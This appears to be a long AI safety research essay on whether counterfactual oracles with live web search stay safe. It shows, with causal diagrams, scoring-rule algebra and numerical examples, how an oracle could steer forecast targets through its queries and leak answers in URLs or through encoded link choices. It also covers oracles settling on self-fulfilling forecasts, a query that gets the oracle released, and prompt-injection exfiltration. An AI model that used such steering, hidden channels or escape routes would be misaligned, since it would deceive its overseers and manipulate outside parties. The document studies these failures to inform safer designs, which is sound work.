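A causal influence diagram of an erased episode would contain two decisions, the query and the answer. One arrow runs from the query to the web's reply and another from the reply to the answer. The state of the world has arrows to both the reply and the target, so the reply can be informative about the target. The answer and the target each have an arrow to the score. No arrow runs from the answer to the target, because nobody reads the answer. On the live web, however, an arrow may run from the query to the target, and the designers can leave it out only if they know that the query doesn't affect the target.

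In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to test such diagrams for what they call an instrumental control incentive, which exists when a system can use its decision to influence some variable X as a means to a better score. The incentive is present if the choice of decision would still affect the expected score when the decision could act only on X and everything else stayed as it is under the system's best policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the score.

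Their example is a system that recommends posts and scores by getting clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to control opinions. The system might show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

The theorem covers a single decision. Everitt and colleagues note that earlier work reduced problems with several decisions to this form by fixing a policy for the later ones. For the searching oracle, we can fix the honest answer to every possible reply and treat the query as the only decision. Two chains of arrows then run from the query to the score, one through the reply and the answer, and the other through the target. Because of the second chain, the diagram allows an incentive to control the target. If the designers could remove the arrow from the query to the target,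 only the incentive to get a useful reply would remain.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* distinguishes between influencing a variable to get better information for a decision and influencing it because it affects the score without passing through the decision. If we treat the answer as the decision, an informative query raises the score through the answer, while a steering query raises it without going through the answer. The paper presents counterfactual oracles as reassuring because, whenever they have an incentive to influence the world, they lack the ability. A query in an erased episode gives the oracle both the incentive and the ability. The two-world diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* has the same gap, because a query sent before the answer exists is part of both the counterfactual world and the actual one.

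These diagrams show which incentives are possible but, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, not how strong they are. A chain through the target means that steering would be worthwhile for at least one set of numbers, though it might not be for others.

An oracle can affect the target without having an incentive to control it. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) distinguishes influence that raises a system's score from influence that is a side effect. An oracle might choose a query only for the reply and change the target by accident. The accidental change could be as large as a deliberate one, but a more capable oracle would have no reason to make it larger.

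### One profit and four ways to forecast it

Suppose the oracle must predict a company's profit in millions, and it may send one query or none. Without searching, it expects a profit of 10, with a variance of 9. An informative query would bring back news about the company and reduce the variance to 4. Two steering queries would influence the profit itself. Query A would raise the expected profit to 14 and leave the variance at 9, while query B would hold the profit close to 10, with a variance of 1. The numbers are invented, and how a web request could have such effects is a separate question.

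If the score is the negative squared error, the expected score of an honest answer is minus the variance in profit that remains when the oracle answers. This is −9 with no query, −4 with the informative query, −9 with A and −1 with B. The oracle therefore sends B, which gives it no information about the company but makes the profit easy to forecast.

If the designers use Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule S_g with g(o) = o², an honest answer earns, on average, the square of the expected profit. That is 100 with no query, 196 with A and 100 with B. The reply to the informative query reduces the variance of the profit from 9 to 4, so the forecast varies between possible replies with a variance of 5. Its mean is 10, so its average square is 10² + 5 = 105. The oracle therefore sends A, which has the highest expected score.

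| Query | Mean of F | Variance of F | Variance left after the reply | Expected F² | Squared-error score | S_g score, g(o) = o² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 | 109 | −9 | 100 |
| Informative | 10 | 9 | 4 | 109 | −4 | 105 |
| Steering A | 14 | 9 | 9 | 205 | −9 | 196 |
| Steering B | 10 | 1 | 1 | 101 | −1 | 100 |

The two scores in each row differ by the expected value of F². Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the rules as interchangeable because "the Oracle has no influence over the F² term". This is correct for a sealed oracle in an erased episode. It is also correct for the informative query, which leaves the expected value of F² at 109, so its information is worth 5 points under both rules. The steering queries change F², so the two rules reward them differently. Squared error rewards the oracle for making profits predictable, while S_g with g(o) = o² rewards it for making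 them large.

The direction can depend on a choice as minor as the zero point of a scale. If the designers measure profits from 20 instead of 0, they get g(o) = (o − 20)², which is still strictly convex and still makes the true expectation the best answer. But an expected profit of 14 now earns 36 and one of 10 earns 100, while a query that lowered the expected profit to 6 would earn 196. This rule rewards the oracle for damaging the company. The change of scale would not have changed any of a sealed oracle's answers.

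No strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem altogether. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* cites a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery that every proper rule for probability forecasts comes from a convex function G, and that the expected score of an honest forecast is the value of G at the true distribution. If the rule is strictly proper, G is strictly convex, so some distributions must give higher expected scores than others, and an oracle that can choose among enough of them will prefer one. For the logarithmic rule, which is the usual training loss of language models with its sign reversed, G is minus the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. If the profit follows a bell curve in each case, and the oracle reports the whole curve, the expected scores for the four options are −2.52, −2.11, −2.52 and −1.42, so the oracle would send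 B again.

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same conflict in human forecasters. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a prediction market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will ship may encourage sabotage. They characterise the proper scoring rules that avoid rewarding such actions, and call these rules principal-aligned. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) describes the problem as an agent who takes undesirable actions to improve the accuracy of a prediction. These cases resemble the searching oracle because the forecaster can act on the outcome directly, so hiding a saboteur's forecast would not prevent the sabotage.

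In related problems, the forecaster influences events by advising a decision-maker. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask which scoring rules would lead an expert to honestly report the best action and its likely outcome. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, argues that an agent rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to manipulate the decision-maker towards more predictable actions. Query B similarly makes the profit more predictable. Erasure would deal with this problem if the advice were the system's only output, but it has no effect on a forecaster who can also act.

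Checking the oracle's record would not reveal the steering. After query A, the oracle forecasts 14, and profits in erased episodes average 14. After query B, its forecasts look better than those of an oracle that did honest research. Armstrong's suggestion of comparing forecasts with and without the erasure message would not reveal the steering either, because the oracle has sent the query in both cases and its effect cancels out. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions* makes the general point that an expert with an incentive to bring about more predictable outcomes is undesirable even if its predictions are roughly accurate.

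### Why rare erasure gives no protection

The chance of erasure, ε, might seem to limit the problem, because steering pays only in erased episodes. But it does not affect which query is best. Let V(q) be the expected score in an erased episode after query q and an honest answer. The expected reward is then

E(R | q) = ε · V(q)

Under squared error, B scores 3 points more than the informative query. With ε = 0.01, B's expected advantage is 0.03 per episode. With ε = 0.0001, it is 0.0003, and the oracle still sends B because a smaller ε shrinks every reward in the same proportion.

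Over 10,000 episodes with ε = 0.01, the oracle sends the steering query 10,000 times and is rewarded for it in about 100. In the other 9,900 or so, the query brings no reward but can still change the company's profit. The oracle can't tell which episodes will count, so it answers carefully and sends the steering query in every one.

A fixed penalty for each query, deducted whether or not erasure happens, would make ε matter, but it would stop honest research before it stopped steering. At ε = 0.01, the informative query is worth 0.05 more than no query, and B is worth 0.08 more. A penalty of 0.06 would therefore stop only the informative query.

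The contrast is sharper under the worst-case assumption of Armstrong and O'Rourke, in which some output e would get the oracle released and earn it the maximum reward. Erasure removes the reason to give e as an answer. But suppose some query would have the same effect as e. The oracle would send it while the episode was still open, and an erased episode about a share price three months ahead stays open for three months. If the query leads to the oracle's release or to control of the scorer within that time, the oracle can collect the reward. An oracle as capable as the paper assumes would therefore send this query every time. Since the design fails in the hardest case when queries are live, we can no longer infer that it is safe in easier ones.

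### When a query gives the answer away

A query can also contain the answer itself. Suppose the oracle has arrived at a profit of 12 million and searches for the company's name together with that figure to see whether any analyst agrees. A machine later erases the answer, but the operators of the search engine could still read the copy in the query. A steering query leaves the equation E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) intact once the query is fixed, but a leaked answer can break it because the target may then depend on o.

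The effect of a leak depends on whether the oracle can still change its answer afterwards. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, one company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read a prediction, and 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the prediction if people read one. Suppose a leaked prediction affects investors as much as a published one. If the oracle can leak one figure and then answer with another, the leak is a steering query. Under S_g with g(o) = o², the oracle might leak a prediction of 20, which raises the profit to 16.2, and then correctly answer 16.2.

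If the answer has to match the leaked figure, honesty fails as well. This could happen if the system takes its final answer from a draft that the oracle has already included in a search. The expected score of an answer o is then

o² + (4.2 + 0.6o − o) · 2o = 0.2o² + 8.4o

For positive answers, this reward rises without limit as o grows. An answer of 20 earns 248 although the profit turns out to be 16.2, whereas the self-fulfilling answer of 10.5 earns only 110.25. Under squared error, the oracle would choose 10.5, which is accurate but is the kind of self-fulfilling prophecy that erasure was meant to rule out.

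The closest precedent in the original paper is its rule against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the two oracles' answers, users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle reports E(F | E₁), which may include the effect of people reading the second oracle's answer. A search query that leaks the prediction causes the same problem with only one oracle. Users want to know what happens if nobody reads the prediction, but somebody may have read it in the query even though the answer was erased.

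Rubi and Johannes describe in an Alignment Forum post how this can happen without web access. Operators who want an answer may repeat or rephrase a question after an erasure, and the later answers reveal something about the hidden one. The training signal then comes from a world that the oracle's predictions have influenced, which pushes the oracle towards self-fulfilling predictions. Rubi and Johannes also consider two companies that each have a counterfactual oracle. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other's, and the two can only settle on self-fulfilling forecasts. Web search would make such interactions easier, since an oracle could find other systems' published forecasts in its search results and expose its own through its queries.

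A filter that blocked the exact figure would not stop every leak. An oracle that reads a company's accounts and then searches for insolvency lawyers has revealed much of its forecast without stating a number. Any query that depends on the oracle's reasoning so far carries some information about its answer. How much this matters depends on who reads the query and whether they can affect the outcome being forecast.

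### When the argument survives

The argument still holds if the target cannot depend on the query. The distribution of F in erased episodes is then the same for every query, so a search can raise the score only by informing the oracle. Questions about settled facts, such as how much rain fell in a city last year, meet this condition. A question about how often people will search for a certain phrase this month does not, because the oracle can change the total by searching for it.

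The condition applies to the value the scorer records as well as to the fact itself. If the scorer reads that value from a web page that the oracle's requests can alter, the oracle could change it even for a question about last year's rainfall. Searching a stored copy of the web would remove this influence, as long as nothing about the search left the system, but the information would be older.

The argument also holds if the designers fix the queries in advance, so that every episode on a given question uses the same query, q₀. The query might still change the target, but the oracle doesn't choose it, so the oracle can estimate E(F | E, q₀) but not influence it. In the causal diagram, the query is no longer a decision. The same query goes out in the episodes where people read the answer, so the forecast they receive already includes its effect.

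The timing and order of the requests, and any links the oracle follows, have to be fixed too. If the oracle picks from a list of eight approved queries and B is on the list, it will pick B. If the designers try out many sets of queries and keep the one with the best scores, they may themselves end up selecting for steering. Fixed queries also lose much of the usefulness of search, since the oracle can't use one result to decide what to look for next.

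The oracle also has no reason to steer if every available steering effect is worth less than the information it would have to give up. How easily this holds depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, raising the expected profit does not improve the score, and B loses to the informative query if it leaves a variance above 4. Under S_g with g(o) = o², the informative query is worth 105, or about 10.25 squared. A steering query that raises the expected profit from 10 by more than 0.25, or about 2.5 per cent, beats it, even though the informative query removes five ninths of the variance. Even perfect knowledge of the profit would be worth only 109, and a rise of 0.45 beats that.

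This comparison also assumes that the oracle must give up information in order to steer. With a single query, it must choose between learning about the company and influencing it. An oracle that can search fifty times gives up only one search by steering, and the fiftieth search may add very little. Suppose earlier searches have reduced the variance to 4, another informative search would reduce it to 3.9, and a steering query would reduce it to 3.8. Under squared error, the oracle sends the steering query. A single request can also return useful news while changing the target, in which case the oracle gives up nothing.

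To rely on this condition, the designers would need an upper limit on how much any query available to the oracle could affect the target, and they would have to set it without knowing which queries a more capable oracle might find.

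## What does a search or a page visit leave behind, and who reads it?

A search or a page visit leaves a record on at least one outside computer, and usually on several. The people who run those computers can read the record, and their programs can act on it. A single record will rarely change anything that users ask an oracle to predict. Requests have larger effects when they are sent in great numbers or written for others to read. Traces also matter because the same oracle in a later episode, or a different oracle, may find them when it searches the web.

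### What one request sends, and to whom

Suppose the oracle searches the web for news about the company whose profit it has to predict. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides web search by AI systems into two operations. In a search, the system submits a query to a search engine and receives a ranked list of addresses with text snippets. In a visit, it opens one of the pages and extracts what it needs.

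The search provider receives the words of the query, the time and usually something that identifies the account. If the oracle searches for the company's name together with "unpaid suppliers", the provider learns that someone suspects unpaid bills. The owners of the websites in the results need not learn anything at this stage.

To visit a page, the oracle's software first asks a name service where to find the server that holds it, so the operator of the name service can learn which site the oracle is about to visit. The software then sends the server a short message containing the word GET, the location of the page, the name of the site and a few technical details, such as which kinds of compression it can handle. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the internet standard also known as RFC 9110, defines what these messages mean. It notes that most servers add information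 about the request to a log after every response.

A web address can contain a message, because anyone can add text after a question mark at the end and the browser sends that text to the server with the rest of the address. In OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell describe how attackers exploit this. An attacker puts instructions on a web page telling an AI system to fetch an address on the attacker's site, with the user's email address or a document title added to the end. The attacker then reads the data in the site's log. The user may not notice, because the system can send the request in the background while it loads an image or previews a link.

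Spânu and Shadwell are concerned with users' private data, and OpenAI's safeguard is to automatically load only addresses that an independent crawler has already found. An oracle could send out its forecast through the same channel without an attacker prompting it, as long as it could write its own addresses. A list of trusted sites would not fully close the channel, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. The oracle might request a page from a trusted site and end up contacting a server that its designers never approved.

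Other computers may also handle the request on its way to the server. Fielding and colleagues warn that these intermediaries can have access to personal and proprietary information, and that the parties to an exchange often don't know they are there. Encryption hides the page's location and any text sent with the request from ordinary eavesdroppers, but not from the destination server or an intermediary that decrypts the traffic to do its work.

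### Why a "safe" request can still change something

Designers might try to limit these effects by letting the oracle read pages but not write to them. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, seems to make this possible. A GET request asks for a copy of a page, whereas a POST request submits data, such as a completed form or a bulletin board message. A PUT request replaces what is stored at an address, and a DELETE request removes it. Fielding and colleagues class GET and three other request methods as "safe".

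Under their definition, a method is safe if the sender does not request or expect any change on the server. The server may still change something, but the sender "cannot be held accountable for it". This divides responsibility sensibly between browsers and websites, but it is much less reassuring for an oracle's designers, because the oracle's score depends on what happens to the target, regardless of who is to blame.

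Fielding and colleagues give examples of side effects. Log entries can fill up a server's storage and make it fail. Following an advertisement often charges the advertiser's account. Some editing software puts commands into web addresses, such as "page?do=delete", so a program can delete a page by following a link. The standard requires site owners to disable such commands for safe requests. If they don't, programs that visit every link to check it or to build a search index can do unintended damage.

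A server may also run a program with the request as its input. In an injection attack, someone writes a request so that the server mistakes part of it for a database command. Fielding and colleagues call the weakness behind such attacks extremely common, although it is easy to prevent. An oracle that can write its own addresses could in principle exploit this weakness with a GET request.

The older text in Connected's *Safe Methods* already acknowledges this loophole. It says that nobody can ensure that a GET request has no side effects, and that side effects are considered a feature on some sites. Designers who restrict an oracle to GET requests are relying on the owner of every site it visits to have followed the rules.

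### The effect of a single request

A single request has well-documented but mostly tiny effects. It adds a line to a log, and it may also charge an advertiser a small amount or leave a copy of a page in a cache, which lets servers answer later requests faster. A request that follows a deletion link or carries an injection attack could do more, but only on a badly built site. It could affect a company's profit only if the site also mattered to the company, which is possible, but nothing in the HTTP standard suggests that this is common.

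An oracle can more easily affect a target that is a record of web activity. If users ask how many people will visit a page this week, the oracle's own visit may add one to the count. Sites that count only human visitors would try to exclude that visit.

OpenAI considered this risk when it built an early browsing system. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer questions using a text-based browser, with live web access during both training and use. They gave the example of a model that edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. They thought that if a model with access to web forms stumbled on this trick, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen it, even if no human demonstrator had ever used it.

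"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low. The model could only send queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine and follow links that already existed, so it couldn't directly edit anything. The paper said a capable enough system might find a way around these limits, but WebGPT seemed far from capable of that. It argued that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise with the model's abilities, even during training. It also suggested tripwire tests, which are traps meant to catch a model early if it exploits its web access.

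WebGPT was restricted more tightly than a system that can make any GET request. It could only follow existing links, so it could not add its own text to an address. The only text it could compose and send was its search queries, which went to one company. But following an existing link can still delete a page or charge an advertiser. The judgement that the risk was very low therefore depended heavily on the model being weak, and it applied to a system from 2021. That judgement would be hard to extend to the oracle in Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument, which they assume to be arbitrarily intelligent.

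### The effect of many similar requests

The small effects of individual requests can add up. Under the HTTP standard, repeating a safe request should have the same intended effect as sending it once, but the server may log each repetition separately. A thousand visits can therefore count as a thousand in the figures the site's owner sees.

An oracle might need many requests to lower a company's profit by running up its advertising charges. Suppose the company from the earlier example expects a profit of 10 million dollars, and the designers measure profit from 20 million, so the scoring rule rewards lower profits. Suppose also that each click on the company's advertisements costs it one dollar and brings no sales. One click would then gain the oracle about 0.00002 points, so it would have to click about 247,000 times to gain more than the 5 points that an informative search was worth under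 this rule. A limit of fifty requests per episode would rule this out, and advertising networks try to discard automated clicks anyway. But a limit on each episode does not limit the combined effect of thousands of episodes that all send the same request.

The abuse of site-search pages is the best-documented case in which large numbers of web addresses had visible effects. Many websites repeat a visitor's search terms on the results page. Anyone can write an address that contains an advertisement as the search term, and whoever opens it sees the advertisement on the site's own page. Spammers publish links to these addresses, search engines find the links, and the advertisements appear in search results under the name of a hospital or a police agency.

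Torchbox's *On the exploit of Google's indexing of Search Results pages* describes how this affected the web agency's clients in October 2023. Of the 98 websites the agency checked, 14 were affected, although nobody had broken into them or changed any data stored on them. In *Into the Dark*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the practice on a much larger scale with the help of Baidu, a leading Chinese search engine. They found 3,222,864 such addresses on 10,209 websites, mostly promoting pornography and gambling. Baidu's search logs indicated that the promoted sites had reached millions of users in four days. The researchers also confirmed the practice on Google and Bing.

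A read-only oracle would find this hard to copy. Visiting such an address shows the page to the visitor, but other people will find it only if the address appears where a search engine looks. The spammers publish links on sites they control, but the oracle has no such site. It would need a website that displays its visitors' recent searches, or some other page that publicly repeats its request.

Read requests sometimes lead to new pages without a spammer. Martin Splitt of Google, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google May Treat Search Box Pages As A Site Quality Issue*, describes how search pages can become "infinite crawl spaces". A results page offers "did you mean" links, Google's crawler follows them, and each one produces another results page with more links. His colleague John Mueller adds that trying to crawl all these pages can put a heavy load on the server. This is evidence that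 automated reading can affect a website unintentionally, but the idea that anyone has used it to change a company's profits remains conjecture.

### Requests that someone is meant to read

The number of requests matters less if the right person reads one of them. Someone who works for the company might find a sentence in a server log and act on it. Yoast's *Is your site the victim of internal site search spam?* describes a crude commercial version. Anyone can write a program that sends advertisements as search requests to many websites, and the text may then appear in server logs and in the statistics that site owners read. Yoast, which makes search optimisation software, calls this a cheap form of advertising. This method doesn't depend on a published link, unlike the indexed spam pages.

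People can therefore already send text to strangers through read requests, but it is much less clear how often anyone acts on that text. A site owner who sees an advertisement for fake watches in a log will probably ignore it. An oracle as capable as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume might write something far more persuasive, but that is an assumption about the oracle that no web measurements support.

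The reader could also be another AI system. The attacks that Spânu and Shadwell describe work because AI systems sometimes follow instructions in the text they read. If a company used an AI system to summarise its server logs, an oracle's request could contain instructions for that system. Servers do log addresses, and AI systems do sometimes mistake data for instructions, but the complete chain from an oracle's search to another system's action is conjecture.

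Blocking long or suspicious queries would help, but the oracle can also send information by choosing which links to follow. Armstrong and O'Rourke face a similar problem with their low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list of safe answers. In their example, the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, enough to pick one of 32 options, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The designers might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. The two oracles could then collude to produce a dangerous 10-bit message from two harmless halves, unless the designers can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle.

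A searching oracle could do this alone. Picking one of 32 links sends 5 bits to anyone who can see the choice. Fifty picks from pages with ten links each send about 166 bits, roughly the content of a short sentence. To read the message, someone would have to see the choices and know how to decode them, but an ordinary site owner sees only the visits to one site and has no codebook. Another copy of the oracle might well work out the code, so traces that mean nothing to people could still affect later episodes.

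### Episodes that share one web

The original argument treats each episode as separate. Only erased episodes stay open after the oracle answers, so episodes never overlap if the operators wait for each erased episode to finish before asking anything else.

A popular service could hardly stop answering questions for three months after each erasure. Suppose it answers 100 questions a day and erases one answer in 100. During a three-month erased episode, it would run about 9,000 other episodes, and people would read about 8,910 of those answers. If the oracle in the erased episode left a forecast where later episodes could find it, the oracle in one of them might take it seriously and repeat it to a user as evidence, even without trying to cooperate. The forecast could then affect the outcome it predicted before the scorer records that outcome.

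This gives the oracle a motive to leave traces, because others find them while its own episode is still open. The oracle cannot change traces from episodes that have already ended, so those are part of the world it has to predict. They could still reveal an erased answer to a later episode. Commenters on the sealed design also raised the possibility of an oracle that reasons about what similar oracles probably did before it. Old traces would help such an oracle, because on a shared web it could look for what its predecessors left.

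Some traces are unintentional. The HTTP standard by Fielding and colleagues allows a cache to store the response to one GET request and reuse it for later ones. If one episode visits a page, a later episode may therefore receive that older copy. The effect is small, but two episodes that share a cache are not fully separate.

### Several oracles and one target

Published answers link oracles much more directly than traces in a log do. A company's operators can obey Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against putting an erased question to a second oracle, but they cannot stop another company from asking its own oracle the same question. Commenters on the design have pointed out that oracles with uncoordinated erasures would learn from one another, since erasing one oracle's output leaves the others' visible.

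Suppose that k oracles forecast the same profit and that each has its own independent erasure, with probability ε. Users want to know what the profit would be if nobody read any of the forecasts:

E(F | E₁, E₂, …, E_k)

But the first oracle learns only from episodes in which its own answer disappears, so it reports E(F | E₁). When E₁ happens, the chance that all the other answers disappear too is

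ε^(k−1)

For three oracles and ε = 0.01, this is 1 in 10,000. In the other 9,999 cases, people can read at least one forecast. Since the first oracle's answer is erased in only 1 in 100 episodes, nobody sees any forecast in only one episode in a million, on average.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, a company makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the forecast if people do. Suppose two companies run identical oracles, each of which starts by forecasting 6. When one oracle's answer is erased, people nearly always read the other's, so the average profit in the erased episodes is about 7.78. Both oracles learn to forecast 7.78, which raises the average to 8.84. They then learn to forecast 8.84, which raises it to 9.47. The forecasts eventually settle at 10.39, close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5.

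| Oracles with independent erasures | Chance that all other answers disappear too | Forecast they settle on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | certain (there are no others) | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 10.39 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.50 |

The calculation assumes that people react to any published forecast as they do in the simulation, and that the oracles all give the same figure. Each oracle honestly predicts what happens when its own answer is missing, so the result does not require any of them to manipulate anyone. Rubi and Johannes expected this kind of drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts in oracles without web access, and in this calculation two oracles seem to be enough to cause most of it.

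A sealed oracle has to learn from many erased episodes how the other forecasts affect profits. Web search would speed this up, because the oracle could look up the latest forecast before it answers. If it found a published forecast of 10, it could immediately predict a profit of 10.2.

### How often searching systems find posted answers

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the company Scale AI, gives some idea of how readily a searching system uses an answer that someone else has posted. The researchers tested three search-based systems made by Perplexity on three sets of test questions. Copies of the questions and their correct answers were available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. The researchers logged every page the systems retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if one of those pages was a Hugging Face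 copy of the test.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, the systems found such a copy for about 3.4 per cent of questions. The rate was 1.0 to 1.2 per cent on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and 1.9 to 4.2 per cent on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Sometimes a system worked out its own answer, then found the posted one and adopted that instead. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on contaminated questions for one system and 20 points higher for another.

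The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15 per cent. This is better evidence that the posted answers made a difference, although the results on GPQA were mixed. Systems did no better on GPQA questions where they found a copy than on the others, and one system showed a benefit only in the blocking experiment.

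Han and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They identified copies by web address, so they would have missed answers on blogs or in papers. Systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's previews.

Wang and colleagues looked for posted answers across the wider web, using six sets of medical questions. They had a language model judge whether each page a system opened revealed the answer. The main system they tested, Tongyi Deep Research, found posted answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied. When it had found a posted answer, it was right about 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84.4 per cent when it had found only signs of the test. Wang and colleagues assume that the two groups of questions were equally difficult, so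 this comparison is weaker evidence than Scale AI's blocking experiment. In a separate test, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set, MedQA.

People had posted these exam answers, and none of the systems was a counterfactual oracle, so the studies don't show that one system's searches can pass information to another. They do support the simpler worry that, if other oracles' forecasts are on the web, a searching oracle will probably find some of them and sometimes prefer them to its own reasoning.

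Han and colleagues warn that publishing a system's search logs can leak test questions and answers beyond their original source, but they released the full logs of their own experiments so that others could check them. An oracle's operators would face the same choice. Publishing its searches would let outsiders look for signs of steering, but it would also expose the oracle's reasoning to searches in later episodes.

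### Sharing the erasure draw

The usual remedy for several oracles is to make one random draw for all of them. If the draw calls for an erasure, every oracle's answer to the question is erased, so each oracle can learn what happens when nobody reads any of the answers. In the example, sharing the draw raises the chance that the other two answers are erased along with the first from 1 in 10,000 to certainty, and all three oracles go back to forecasting 6.

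Besides sharing a random number, the owners would have to agree on which questions the draw covers and how long it stays in force. It would have to cover every question about the same target, including reworded questions and questions about closely related quantities, such as the company's share price. It would also have to stay in force until the scorer recorded the outcome, because if users could ask again a week after an erasure, the new answer would affect the profit that the first oracles were trying to predict. After an erasure on a three-month forecast, users would therefore go three months without an answer from any oracle in the arrangement.

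One oracle outside the arrangement could undo most of the benefit. Suppose three companies share their draw and a fourth uses its own, also with ε = 0.01. When the three shared answers disappear, people can still read the fourth 99% of the time. The oracles then settle on 10.39 again, as two oracles with separate draws would.

Search also makes the draw harder to time. Companies that share a draw have to tell one another the result, and they may want to publish it so that outsiders can check it. If they made the draw before the oracles answered, an oracle might find the result online, learn that its episode would not be rewarded and stop answering carefully. The companies would therefore have to collect all the answers and stop all the searches before making the draw. Even then, they could hide only the answers, because search engines and websites would already have received the queries.

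## Would a trained system learn to use its searches to change outcomes?

A trained system probably wouldn't discover by trial and error that its searches slightly change outcomes, because random variation in its scores would hide the effect. It could discover large effects quickly, and a system that understood the world well enough could foresee an effect without trying it. Nobody seems to have tested whether search systems trained on the live web discover or foresee such effects.

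So far, the oracle has been an ideal reasoner that always sends the query with the highest expected reward. A trained system does what its training has made likely, which may not be to send that query. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score. Training reveals the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. The algebra and causal diagrams show only that an incentive to steer can be present.

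### Why a query needs a different kind of training

An answer is easy to correct. If the oracle forecasts a profit of 10 and the label is 14, the formula for squared error shows that the forecast should have been higher, and by how much. Wei Dai originally considered this kind of supervised training safer than reinforcement learning because it seemed to rule out exploiting the reward. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and training reinforces whatever scores well.

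A query has no label, because nobody knows what the correct search would have been. The query also affects the score through outside servers, so no formula gives the effect of changing its words. People could write sample queries for the oracle to imitate, but *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, notes that this requires labelled examples, whereas reinforcement learning lets a system explore search strategies and adjust them to results such as the accuracy of its answers. Another survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), lists Search-R1, whose reward depends on whether its final answer exactly matches the correct one.

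*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains how a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), passes such a reward back to the searches. The system attempts the same question several times. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, an attempt that scores 0.9 has an advantage of 2. GRPO applies that advantage to every word of the attempt, including the words of its searches.

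Training therefore makes the searches in a high-scoring attempt more likely, whether they helped by finding useful news or by changing the company's profit. The final score alone can't separate these two effects. Designers could avoid this problem by rewarding searches in some other way, such as by whether people approve of them.

Rewarding only the final score is also a poor way to train a system to search. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained two small language models this way and found that they often skipped necessary searches, repeated the same query or sent malformed ones. The smaller model had such faults in about 23 per cent of its attempts. When the researchers first rewarded it for retrieving pages that contained the answer, the figure fell to about 7 per cent. *ECHO* (2026) reports a larger gap for systems that learn to ask questions. Those trained with credit for individual turns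 solved 70.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.8 per cent for those trained using GRPO with one score for the whole episode. If a single score often fails to train a system not to repeat queries, it is even less likely to train it to exploit a faint effect on the world.

### How small effects drown in noise

Suppose a steering query improves the oracle's squared-error score by 0.001 on average, while scores vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.2. After n rewarded episodes with this query and n with another, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error, or typical random error, of 0.2 × √(2/n). The improvement reaches two standard errors when

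n = 8 × 0.2² / 0.001² = 320,000

With ε = 0.01, that means 32 million episodes in total with each query. An effect ten times as large needs only a hundredth as many.

| Improvement in score | Rewarded episodes with each query | All episodes with each query, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 320,000 | 32 million |
| 0.01 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 3,200 |

Every rewarded episode adjusts the system a little, even before a difference is statistically clear. The steering effect slightly favours the steering query each time, but noise also shifts the system. Over n episodes, the total push from the effect grows in proportion to n, while the typical push from noise grows in proportion to √n. The effect therefore begins to dominate after about as many episodes as it takes for the difference to become statistically clear.

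For a yes-or-no question, an honest forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Raising the probability of an event from 80 to 81 per cent lowers this error by about 0.006, and detecting that improvement would take about 8,600 rewarded episodes with each query. Raising it from 50 to 51 per cent lowers the error by only 0.0001, which would take 32 million episodes with each query to detect.

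The oracle must also happen to try the steering query. Suppose it does so in one episode in 1,000. Even if the other query's average is already known exactly, detecting an improvement of 0.001 takes 160,000 rewarded tries of the steering query. That requires 160 million rewarded episodes, or 16 billion episodes counting unrewarded ones.

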